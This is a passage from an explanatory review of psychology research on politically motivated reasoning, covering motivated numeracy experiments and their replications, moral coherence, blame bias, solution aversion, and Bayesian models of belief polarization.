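| Liberal Democrat | the ban lowered crime (concordant) | 32 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | the ban raised crime (concordant) | 21 (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrat | the ban raised crime (discordant) | 11 (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | the ban lowered crime (discordant) | 3 (± 16) |

Selective effort would produce roughly this pattern. The pattern also counts against the idea that participants ignored the numbers and just gave their party's answer. If they had, the less numerate would have done as well as the more numerate on concordant tables.

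The evidence that politics affected the answers is much stronger than the evidence that numeracy enlarged the effect. The increase from 25 to 45 points has a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points, and the interaction that tests for it most directly has a p-value of about 0.03. The top tenth contained only about 110 people. Roughly half of them saw a gun table, and dividing those by party and by version leaves about 14 in each group. The model was fitted to everyone's answers, not only this group's, but the result still needs to be replicated.

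Kahan and colleagues unexpectedly found that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed the ban raising crime than when it showed the ban lowering it. They suggest that many people of all political outlooks already expected a ban not to work. If so, expectations can change how people read a table, and some of the gap between the parties may come from liberals and conservatives expecting different results.

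### Judging a test of open-mindedness

Kahan had tested the same idea in an experiment the previous summer, with 1,750 Americans and evidence that involved no table. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013), participants first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, including the bat-and-ball problem. The average score was 0.65 out of 3. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is.

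A control group read only that psychologists believe it is. A second group also read that, in a recent study, people who accept the evidence for climate change had done better on the test than people who reject it. A third group read that people who reject it had done better.

In the control group, people on the left and right both gave the test an average rating of 3.0. Among those who read that climate sceptics had done worse on it, the left gave 3.5 and the right 2.4. Among those who read that sceptics had done better, the left gave 2.6 and the right 3.1. Each side rated the test higher when told that people like themselves had done better on it, and by about the same amount. Liberals and conservatives also scored about equally on the test. Both findings are awkward for psychologists who think that conservatives are especially prone to motivated reasoning.

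The effect grew with test scores in only one of the two groups. Among people told that sceptics had done better, the gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans in the chance of accepting the test was 28 points larger (± 19) for those with two correct answers than for those with none. Among those told that sceptics had done worse, it was 8 points larger (± 11), which could easily be chance. Kahan presents the experiment as showing that the most reflective people are the most likely to reason ideologically, but his theory predicted the increase in both groups. In the group where the gap grew, low scorers hardly divided along party lines, perhaps because they hadn't worked out what the supposed finding implied about their side.

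The experiment also doesn't clearly show that anyone reasoned badly. A liberal who is already convinced that climate sceptics are closed-minded has some reason to doubt a test that ranks them as open-minded, just as we would doubt a thermometer that showed ice to be hotter than steam. The gun-ban task is a better test of whether people reason badly, because they can work out the right answer whatever they believe about guns.

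### Attempts to repeat the result

The gun-ban experiment had two results that others might try to replicate. People read tables more accurately when the correct answer fit their political views (claim A), and this difference was larger among more numerate people (claim B). Researchers have used the name "motivated numeracy" for both.

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) showed 746 people, most of them British, a table about whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalization among immigrants. They measured participants' politics with Kahan's two worldview scales. Egalitarians became less likely to read the table correctly when it showed the strict policy working, and people who favour hierarchy became more likely to. The researchers describe this as reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but they found no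 sign that the gap was larger among more numerate people (p = 0.72 and 0.87 for the two scales).

This was not a strong test of claim B. Connor and colleagues planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money before reaching that number. According to their simulations, their final sample could reliably detect only an interaction nearly twice as large as the political effect they had found. Participants also got an average of 5.4 of the 7 numeracy questions right, which made it hard to distinguish the very numerate from the fairly numerate. Before seeing the table, everyone spent about ten minutes researching the subject online, which may have changed how they approached the table.

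Two replications found both results. Kahan and Peters repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people, and Nurse and Grant found the same pattern among 504 Australians in an experiment about climate change. However, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) classified ten earlier attempts by independent teams as one success (Nurse and Grant), six failures and three mixed results.

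Some of the failed replications are much stronger evidence than others. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that it was stronger among the numerate. They had only 55 participants, nearly all of them liberal, and a guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), used their paper as an example of how not to do a replication. In Sweden, Lind and colleagues asked about refugees and crime. People with a global outlook were more likely to read the table correctly when it showed immigration reducing crime, and people with a national outlook were more likely to do so when it showed immigration increasing crime, but again the gap was not larger among the numerate.

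Researchers disagree about how to classify one replication. Stagnaro and colleagues count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, among the mixed results, but three of the researchers who ran it later described it, in a paper on the pandemic, as a failure to find the pattern.

*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports the only one of these experiments that also found evidence against claim A. A week before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers gave Americans tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccine side effects and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. Party made no detectable difference to how the 1,114 Democrats and Republicans in the analysis read any of the tables, although the two parties disagreed sharply about the pandemic at the time.

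Prior beliefs did seem to affect how people read the tables. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 or influenza had a dry cough, a question without any party line. When the numbers showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of participants read them correctly. When the numbers showed the opposite, 91% read them incorrectly. Maguire and colleagues conclude that people relied on their expectations and didn't think very hard. The experiment provides less evidence about claim B, because more numerate participants were no more accurate on the political tables than others. If numeracy didn't help with the task, the results can't show whether people used it selectively.

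### A larger test with a better sample

Kahan and Peters argued that the failed replications might be due to small convenience samples, which are made up of people who were easy to recruit. In his 2013 paper, Kahan had pointed out that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, lean left, have often seen the reflection test before, and sometimes misreport which country they are in. These problems are a good reason to set aside a result from 55 people who are nearly all liberal. But the original study also recruited its participants online, through the polling company YouGov, and Kahan and colleagues described them only as "nationally diverse".

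To meet the objection, Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people in January 2022 from AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects its members by probability sampling from the whole American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Stagnaro and colleagues also published their analysis plan in advance. Each participant stated a position on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes, took a nine-question numeracy test, and then read a table about that topic with the same four numbers that Kahan and colleagues had used.

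People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it was concordant. The difference was still 8.1 points after the researchers adjusted for whether the table matched what the person already believed about the policy's effects. More numerate people were also more likely to be right but, unlike in the original study, numeracy helped almost equally with both kinds of table. The slope relating numeracy to accuracy was 0.111 on concordant tables and 0.110 on discordant tables, whereas in the made-up example earlier, skill helped three times as much with concordant tables.

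The results for guns alone are even less favourable to claim B. A concordant gun table raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy, but by only 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among those above it. This is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues found, and closer to what the science comprehension thesis predicts. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), and only about 470 people saw a gun table. Taxation was the only topic that leaned the way Kahan's theory predicts, and that result wasn't significant either (p = 0.069).

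This experiment supports claim A but not claim B. Politics affected how people read the numbers, but by much less than the 25 to 45 points in the original study, and the people who were best with numbers were more accurate even when they disliked the answer. The experiment is the best single test of the two claims described so far, with twice as many people as the original and a sample that one of the original researchers had accepted.

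*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) reports two studies in Britain, with 556 and 1,198 people. Each person read two tables with opposite results on whether stricter rules reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This improved on the usual design because the researchers could measure how far each person leaned towards one answer instead of inferring it from group averages. People leaned towards the answer that suited their attitude to the rules, and numerate people did so as much as anyone else. But numerate people were better at noticing that the two tables conflicted.

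Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, used the gun-control and skin-cream problems again with 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. They found no motivated numeracy when they grouped people by party and ideology, but they did find it when they grouped them by whether they had said, before seeing the table, that gun control was likely to increase or decrease crime. This question measured a prior belief about the facts, so numerate people may rely more on what they already think is true than on what their party would like. However, Stagnaro and colleagues looked for this effect of prior beliefs in a sample more than twice as large and didn't find it. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan only after collecting and analysing data from 429 of their participants, which makes it harder to rule out that early results influenced their choices.

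Yu and Opfer also tested a remedy. They drew the same numbers as coloured segments on two lines of equal length, one for cities with a ban and one for cities without, so that people could compare the shares by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, whether the data supported people's political views, contradicted them or had nothing to do with them. Much of the error in this task comes from people's difficulty with fractions.

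### Motivation to reason and motivated reasoning

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) that the original result wouldn't have shown what Kahan took it to show, even if it had held up. On their view, the process he describes involves a motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning.

For example, a numerate liberal might see a table showing that the ban lowered crime, where the shortcut suggests that the ban raised it. She dislikes that answer, so she works out the percentages and gets the right one. Her politics gave her a reason to do the arithmetic but did not bias it. With the other gun table, the shortcut suggests that the ban lowered crime. She is satisfied with that answer and stops, so she gets it wrong for the same reason that most people get the skin cream problem wrong. She does not give evidence less weight in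 either case because of the conclusion it supports.

A defender of Kahan could reply that this is too strict. The usual definition of motivated reasoning covers seeking evidence as well as weighing it, and someone who checks only the results she dislikes will end up with beliefs that suit her, however careful each check is. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "motivated reasoning" means. But the distinction also matters in practice, because a person who stopped too early may only need a reason to continue. Ballarini and Sloman found that when they made people consider the competing interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate were more likely than others to choose the correct one even when it contradicted their beliefs. With 55 participants this is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if people already had the skill but hadn't used it.

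The more serious difficulty for Kahan's account is that stopping early may not produce the gap. In one experiment on Stagnaro and colleagues' list of failed replications, 1,202 American online workers each read six tables of varying difficulty. Through an oversight, the first shortcut, comparing the two numbers in the top row, gave the right answer on every table. If people only went wrong by accepting a welcome shortcut, politics should have made little difference here. The shortcut's welcome answer on concordant tables was correct, and a second look at its unwelcome answer on discordant tables would only have confirmed it. Yet people did worse on the discordant tables, at every level of numeracy and even when the sums were easy. Some may have answered from their beliefs about guns or the climate instead of from the table, and some may have seen the right answer and declined to give it.

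## Experiments that vary the moral stakes and measure factual beliefs

In the table-reading experiments, researchers could randomly assign the numbers each person saw, but not the person's politics. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they have read, whom they trust and what they expect a gun ban to do, and any of these could affect how they read a table. Other researchers have kept the facts of a case the same and randomly varied its moral side, such as how wrong an act seems or which group stands to gain from it, before asking a factual question. If the answers differ, the moral change caused the difference, so these experiments test claim A more directly. But if the moral change also gives people some information about the fact, as it sometimes does, a difference in answers doesn't by itself show that values distorted their beliefs.

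### Moral essays on capital punishment

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, had some people read an essay arguing that executing murderers is inherently wrong, and others an essay arguing that it is inherently right. Neither essay contained information about the costs or benefits of executions, such as whether they deter murder, but both moved people's beliefs about those costs and benefits toward the moral argument they had read.

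Suppose an essay persuades a reader that executions are inherently wrong. In the notation used for the handgun ban, this should raise L, here the strength of her moral objection, and she may change her vote. But she has learned nothing about D, the number of murders that executions deter, so her estimate of D should not change.

Liu and Ditto's explanation is moral coherence. On their view, a moral dilemma is a conflict between judging an act by its results and judging it by what kind of act it is. A reader who thinks executions deter 20 murders a year but are inherently wrong faces this conflict, which disappears if she comes to believe that they deter almost none.

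Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, connect this idea with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs clash and reduce the discomfort by changing one of them. Liu and colleagues add that the tendency to confuse what is right with what works makes political conflict worse, because groups with different values also end up believing different facts.

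Liu and Ditto also ran two studies in which they measured people's moral views without trying to change them. One used variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by killing one. The more immoral people thought the killing was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. In the other study, described in Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, 1,567 visitors to a website about moral psychology answered questions on four issues: capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, which conservatives generally accept, and embryonic stem cell research and promoting condoms in sex education, which liberals generally accept. The same pattern appeared, and it was stronger among people with firmer moral convictions, among conservatives, and among those who considered themselves well informed.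 That last result resembles claim B, but people can consider themselves well informed without being good at reasoning.

The essay experiment is the most important of the three because it shows which way the influence ran, but it is less informative about why. A person who comes to dislike a policy may rate everything about it lower without feeling any conflict between principle and results. Researchers could separate this from moral coherence by comparing participants' prior beliefs. If coherence is the reason, beliefs should shift most among people who had thought executions were effective, since the essay against executions creates a dilemma only for them.

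Whatever the mechanism, the need to protect one's standing in a group explains these results poorly. The essay may have changed a reader's own moral view, but it didn't change what her friends or her party thought, and no party has a position on the trolley problem. Dan Kahan wrote in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* that Liu and Ditto's findings are in keeping with research on culturally motivated cognition, and the motives of moral coherence and group loyalty can work together. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto suggest in *What is right is right* that people first come to see an issue as a moral one, then construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral judgment, and then have these beliefs reinforced by those around them. In that case, moral coherence could produce a belief and group loyalty could sustain it.

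### Blame and estimates of harm

Experimenters cannot check people's ratings of how well capital punishment works against a correct answer. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, avoided this problem by asking people to add up a list of costs, which has a correct total.

The researchers started from the observation that people seem to judge a harm as larger when someone meant to cause it. In one of their studies, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about employees who lost part of their pay because of something the head of their company had done. The loss was the same whether he had caused it by mistake or on purpose, but people thought it did more harm when it was deliberate. This isn't clearly an error, because employees whose boss cheats them may also feel betrayed and worry about what he will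 do next, and those are real harms.

The answers in another study are harder to defend. Participants saw the same list of losses suffered by a group of farmers and estimated the total, but some had read that a natural disaster caused the losses and others that a landowner had cheated the farmers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases*, the true total was $2,862. Those who had read about the disaster gave an average of $2,753, about 4% too low, while those who had read about the landowner gave about $5,100, nearly 80% too high.

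Participants might have added to their estimates to punish the landowner, so Ames and Fiske repeated the experiment with incentives to be accurate and to leave out punitive damages. Participants still overestimated the harm. Ames and Fiske also found that the desire to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole effect of intent. This is consistent with people inflating a harm to justify their anger at whoever caused it, but this kind of analysis can't rule out that the larger estimate came first and made them angrier.

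These participants had no party line to follow, and the landowner belonged to no group they were likely to admire or detest. The experiment supports claim A, but as evidence for moral coherence rather than identity-protective cognition. It also had the same kind of correct answer as the gun-ban table, and the error was large.

In six studies reported in *No Child Left Alone* (2016), Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka asked Americans how much danger a child was in when a parent left the child alone for a while. The researchers varied only the reason for the parent's absence, which was either an accident or a decision to go to work, relax or meet a lover. The less acceptable the reason, the more danger people thought the child was in. WGBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016) quotes the researchers as writing that people "also think it is immoral and therefore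 dangerous" to leave children alone.

Participants thought children were safest when their parents were away by accident. If the reason for the absence affects the risk at all, these children should probably be in more danger than the others. Newsday's *Where are their parents?* points out that a parent who chooses to leave can go over the safety rules first, say when she will be back and make sure that the child has a phone, whereas a parent who is unexpectedly prevented from returning has done none of this. One could defend the participants by arguing that a mother who leaves a baby to see her lover might be careless in other ways, so perhaps her baby is in more danger, but this doesn't easily explain why they rated the accidental cases safest.

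Another possibility is that participants didn't believe their own estimates. Someone who wanted to condemn a mother but could only rate the danger to her child might give a high number to express disapproval. Thomas and her colleagues had expected something like this. They also asked some participants whether the mother had done anything morally wrong, and predicted that these participants' estimates of danger would fall because they could express disapproval directly. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that the estimates rose instead. This counts against the idea that the estimates only expressed disapproval, but it may partly reflect a wish to look consistent, since a person who has just called a mother immoral might feel awkward about calling her child perfectly safe.

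The studies of children again point mainly to moral coherence, because the belief that children need constant supervision isn't partisan in the way that beliefs about gun control are. Group standing can't be ruled out, though, since people want other parents to think they are responsible, and exaggerating the danger is one way to show that they are.

### Disliking the remedy

People can also have a stake in a fact because of what others propose to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this with climate change in *Solution Aversion*. They argued that Republicans doubt climate science partly because the best-known remedies, taxes and regulation, conflict with their values, and not only because the problem itself is unwelcome.

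Their participants all read the same scientific forecast of global warming, together with a proposed remedy. According to IFLScience, only 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the remedy involved taxes or government regulation, but 55% did when it was new technology promoted through the free market. Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the remedy.

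Campbell and Kay found the same tendency on the left when they asked about violent home break-ins and suggested either tighter or looser gun laws as the solution. When the suggested solution was looser laws, people who favoured gun control played down how often break-ins happen. This makes it hard to attribute the climate result to something peculiar about conservatives.

Campbell's statement that a proposed solution logically shouldn't influence one's belief in the problem is a little too strong. People who suspect that officials exaggerate environmental problems to gain more power to regulate have a reason, from their point of view, to wonder whether a forecast is honest when it comes with a call for regulation. A call for new technology gives them no such reason. Their distrust may be sincere or merely convenient, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

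The experiment is consistent with either motive. Someone who values free markets may, regardless of what others think, find it easier to keep opposing regulation if he believes the climate isn't warming much. Someone who only wants to get on with his Republican neighbours has the same reason to doubt the forecast when accepting it would put him on the side of regulation.

Making climate messages sound conservative may not be enough to persuade conservatives. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* reported that presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values helped. FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat that study, by Voit and colleagues in 2026, which failed. The appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in their attitudes or in what they said they would do. That experiment varied the wording of the appeal, whereas Campbell and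 Kay varied the policy, so its failure doesn't refute them. But it is a reason to want a good replication of the 33-point difference before relying on it.

### The same film, a different cause

Research on group loyalty in this field goes back to a rough football game between Dartmouth and Princeton in 1951. Students at the two colleges disagreed bitterly about who was to blame. The psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed a film of the game to students at both colleges and asked them to note every infraction they saw. They reported in *They Saw a Game* (1954) that Princeton students saw an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while Dartmouth students saw 4.3. The two groups saw almost the same number by the Princeton team.

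The study wasn't an experiment in the strict sense, because nobody randomly assigned the students to their colleges. The students had also read different accounts of the match in their campus newspapers before watching the film, so they may have been looking for different things.

*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) improved on the design by using the same video of a political demonstration but varying its supposed cause. About 200 American adults watched the video and imagined they were jurors. The police said the demonstrators had threatened people and blocked their way into a building, while the demonstrators said they had only been arguing passionately. Half the participants believed they were watching a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed it was a protest outside a campus recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy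 that then kept openly gay people out of the American military.

Kahan explains in the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”* that participants' answers about what they saw depended on whether the demonstrators' position suited their own values. Participants with opposing worldviews who believed they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. Participants who shared a worldview also disagreed when they believed they were watching different protests.

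American courts protect speech but not threats or obstruction, so a juror who sees a threat whenever she dislikes the message can punish people for their opinions while believing she is punishing them for their conduct. Kahan and colleagues call this danger "cognitive illiberalism".

The label on the video may have given people some information. Anyone who has read about blockades of abortion clinics might expect demonstrators there to block the door, and might interpret an ambiguous scuffle accordingly. If everyone had shared that expectation, both camps should have seen more obstruction at the clinic, but they reacted in opposite directions. This explanation therefore works only if the camps had opposite expectations, which they might have, since each side hears more about the other's bad behaviour.

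Kahan and his colleagues attributed the result to cultural cognition, and it fits that theory better than the experiment with the farmers and their landowner does. But even someone with no group ties might want to think well of demonstrators whose cause she considers just. The experiment changed the protest's group meaning and its moral meaning together, so either group loyalty or moral conviction could explain the result.

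The same is true of the experiment mentioned earlier on who counts as a scientific expert, which Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman reported in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). About 1,500 American adults took part, and the topics were climate change, nuclear waste disposal and carrying concealed handguns. When a highly credentialed scientist described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to consider him an expert. When the same scientist said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so.

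In the same study, people with opposing worldviews also disagreed about what most scientists think. Kahan and his coauthors suggest that this is partly because people count a scientist as an expert only when the scientist agrees with them. If that is right, a person could respect scientific consensus and still be wrong about what it is.

These gaps are several times larger than the nine-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues later found with the table-reading task. One reason is probably that readers can't calculate whether a professor is trustworthy, so they have more room to answer as they like. Another is that, as with the test of open-mindedness, readers who are already confident about the climate have some reason to doubt a source that contradicts them.

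### Judges, lawyers and everyone else

The participants in the protest experiment played jurors, and in *Key Insight* the Cultural Cognition Project asks whether judges have the same bias. For *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) recruited 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked them all to decide two invented cases. In each case, the researchers changed the identity of someone involved in a legally irrelevant way.

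| | Littering | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The defendants left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border. | A police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning centre about someone who had applied to work there. |
| Legal question | Were they depositing "junk" or "debris"? | Did he "knowingly violate" the law if he didn't know that it prohibited this? |
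| One version | Aid workers left the water for people crossing the border illegally. | The centre supported abortion rights, and the applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. |
| Other version | Construction workers left it for themselves while building a border fence. | The centre opposed abortion, and the applicant belonged to a pro-choice group. |
| Camps expected to disagree | Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists |

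Members of the public tended to decide the cases according to their worldviews, and the division was stronger in the littering case than in the disclosure case. In the disclosure case, Kahan and colleagues report that 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians found a violation when the officer had helped the centre that supported abortion rights. The two groups differed when he had helped the centre that opposed abortion, but the share of egalitarian individualists who found a violation rose only eight points, to 60%, even though their values were at stake.

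Judges mostly reached the same results regardless of worldview, and so did lawyers. Law students divided along the same lines as the public, and only modestly less. When judges rated the risks of climate change, legalizing marijuana and other contested matters, however, they divided by worldview much as the public did. Kahan and his colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect judgment, but only when judges and lawyers are doing legal work.

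This result bears on claim B because judges tend to be skilled at deliberate reasoning. In earlier research, state judges averaged 1.23 correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, nearly twice the general population's average. If this skill always made people better at reaching the conclusion they want, judges should have been more biased than the public in deciding cases. Kahan and his colleagues therefore distinguish general reasoning skill from professional judgment, which they describe as a trained ability to recognize patterns. A strong chess player notices at once which features of a position matter, and an experienced doctor recognizes which diagnoses to test. The researchers call the same ability in lawyers "situation sense," a phrase from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. An experienced judge who reads about the water containers notices the words "junk" and "debris" and pays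 little attention to who was going to drink the water.

The comparison between groups has limits. Nobody followed the students to see whether they became less biased as they gained experience, and people who become judges may differ from other law students to begin with. The judges were also volunteers who knew that the study was about legal reasoning, so they may have taken more care than usual to be impartial. Dividing the 253 judges by worldview and version of the case leaves only about 30 in each subgroup, so the study could have missed a small bias.

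A more basic limit is that the judges interpreted statutes. Everyone agreed about what had happened in the desert and what the officer had done. Participants in the protest experiment had to decide whether the demonstrators blocked anyone's path, which is a question of fact. Judges who read a statute impartially might still disagree about what happened in the protest video. The study is therefore good evidence that training can keep people's values from influencing their professional judgments, but it does not show that training does the same for their beliefs about facts.

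*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* suggests that legal expertise may not stop moral judgments from influencing factual ones, at least where blame is involved. Judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated how harmful various actions had been on a nine-point scale. Although the accidental and intentional actions covered the same range of harms, all three groups rated the intentional ones as more harmful, and the effect was very large. Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the untrained group did but intentional harms about the same, so the gap between the two kinds of harm was larger in their ratings. This is what we would expect if Ames and Fiske are right about blame and legal experience does nothing to remove the effect. Legal experience may even strengthen it, since judges spend their careers treating deliberate wrongs as more serious.

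### When people approve of believing beyond the evidence

In all these experiments, researchers treat a belief that changes with someone's moral views as a mistake, but ordinary people don't always agree. The psychologists Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo (2021) asked participants in three studies to evaluate other people's beliefs in everyday situations where the evidence supported one belief and a moral obligation favored another. In a typical case, someone's friend is accused of a crime. The evidence suggests that the friend is guilty, but loyalty seems to require believing that he is innocent.

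Participants often accepted the moral obligation as a legitimate reason for belief. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that it affected their judgments in two ways. In some cases, participants asked for less evidence to accept a morally good belief than a morally risky one. For example, a stranger might conclude that the accused man is guilty once she thinks it 80% likely, whereas his friend might wait until it is 99% likely. The two could agree exactly on how strong the evidence is, so this difference needn't involve any distortion of the likelihood ratio.

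In other cases, participants treated a belief's moral value as a justification in its own right. They sometimes thought that a person ought to hold a belief even though they recognized that the evidence for it was poor. This is much closer to motivated reasoning, except that the participants were open about it.

Participants in these studies judged what someone else should believe, so the results don't show that values cause factual beliefs. But they bear on how much resistance a motivated belief will meet. In Kunda's account, people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it to a dispassionate observer. If observers think that a loyal friend or a decent citizen should give certain beliefs the benefit of the doubt, they will ask for less justification. A person who thinks she has a duty to believe that her friend is innocent may not feel embarrassed when someone points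 out that the evidence suggests otherwise.

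## Telling motive apart from prior belief, trust and insincere answers

People who disagree about a policy often judge the same study differently, with each side finding fault in the results it dislikes. Motivated reasoning can explain this, but a reader can also rate a study poorly because it contradicts what she already had reason to believe, or because she distrusts the people who produced it. She can also give a researcher answers she doesn't believe.

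### Two studies of the death penalty

In the best-known example, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, 1979) gave 48 undergraduates two invented studies of capital punishment, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe its design. The researchers picked the 48 from 151 Stanford students because they gave strong and consistent answers when asked whether they favoured the death penalty, whether it deterred murder, and whether research supported their views. Half supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read a card with one study's result, then a fuller account that included criticisms of its method, and rated the study from −8 to 8. The student then did the same for a study that found the opposite. The average ratings of how convincing the students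 found the studies appear below, with those from Guess and Coppock's replication.

| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters, original | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| 24 opponents, original | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 supporters, replication | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| 68 opponents, replication | −1.5 | 0.7 |

The students also said that reading both studies had strengthened their views. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that people accept evidence for their view at face value and scrutinize evidence against it, so giving both sides the same mixed evidence can push them further apart.

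Later studies have supported the difference in ratings well, but not the claim that the camps move apart. Guess and Coppock found the camps moving apart when they asked people to report how their own views had changed, but they know of no replication that found this by measuring attitudes before and after the reading. The original experiment also had no comparison group, since everyone read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different combinations of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved towards whichever conclusion their evidence favoured, so people can apparently think a study is poor and still be moved a little by it. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) likewise describes polarization after mixed evidence as real but infrequent.

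The remaining question is whether supporters and opponents needed a motive to rate the same two studies in opposite ways.

### Two people, one announcement

Suppose Ann and Bill both think it 50% likely that a new pesticide harms bees, and then a government agency announces that it does. Ann thinks the agency gets such questions right 80% of the time, whether or not the pesticide is harmful. For her, the announcement is four times as probable if the pesticide is harmful (0.8) as if it isn't (0.2), so she moves from even odds to 4:1, or 80%. Bill thinks the agency is right only 30% of the time, so his likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7 and he moves to odds of 3:7, or 30%. Both followed Bayes' rule, but they are now 50 percentage points apart.

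If Bill thought the agency would announce harm whatever the evidence, he would learn nothing from the announcement and stay at 50%. To end up at 30%, he has to think the agency is more likely to announce harm when there is none than when there is some, which is a stranger view than ordinary distrust. Ordinary distrust can leave two people with different beliefs after the same announcement, but it can't explain why their beliefs move in opposite directions.

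Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this can happen. If two people agree on how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true, and how probable if it were false, their beliefs must move in the same direction, however different their priors. Their beliefs can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, as Ann and Bill disagree about the agency.

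Jern and colleagues then built a model of this kind for the death penalty experiment. In it, a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder and an 80% chance that most experts think they don't. She assumes that nine studies in ten reach the true answer when the experts are right, but that when they are wrong, their bias makes a study no better than a coin toss. Two studies with opposite results are much more probable if the experts are wrong (50%) than if they are right (18%). The conflict between the studies therefore suggests to her that the experts are wrong and, since she thinks they probably reject deterrence, that executions deter. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, while that of an opponent with the mirror-image assumptions falls from 20% to about 12%.

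The model is ingenious but fits these students badly. It requires each student to think that the experts disagreed with her, but Lord and colleagues had chosen the students partly for believing that research supported their side. A second model in the same paper avoids this problem. In it, the deterrent effect can be anything from very weak to very strong, and one study finds it very weak while the other finds it very strong. Both results count against a middling effect. A supporter who had thought a very strong effect most likely therefore becomes surer that there is a substantial effect, and an opponent who had thought a very weak effect most likely becomes surer that there isn't. With the paper's numbers, the supporter's probability of a substantial effect rises from 80% to about 85%, and the opponent's falls from 20% to about 15%.

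Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out that the students reasoned in either of these ways. *Rational Irrationality* uses similar models to simulate people updating their beliefs about climate change in opposite directions.

### Do people reason like this?

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, tested the idea on a problem that nobody had feelings about. Adapting a task from Jern and colleagues, they told 314 Americans how common four invented diseases were, then gave them two conflicting test results for a patient. For some participants, Bayes' rule implied that the conflicting results should make them surer of their first diagnosis. Of these, 45% became surer, compared with 31% of a control group. But their average change in confidence was no larger than the control group's,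 so people polarized less than Bayes' rule implied they should. A model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at once fitted the answers best.

In a second experiment, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues added a motive. Participants now read about a problem in their home state, such as acid in its lakes, and half read that one of the possible causes would be expensive to deal with and would raise their taxes by 5%. This group saw the issue as affecting them more, but the prospect of higher taxes had no detectable effect on how they responded to the evidence. Every model that included a motive fitted worse than the same kind of model without one.

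An imaginary tax rise is a weak motive and has nothing to do with anyone's standing in a group, so this isn't much evidence against identity-protective cognition. Politics did affect the prior, though. Liberals and moderates started out more inclined than conservatives to blame human activity for the acid, whatever the researchers had told them about how common each cause was.

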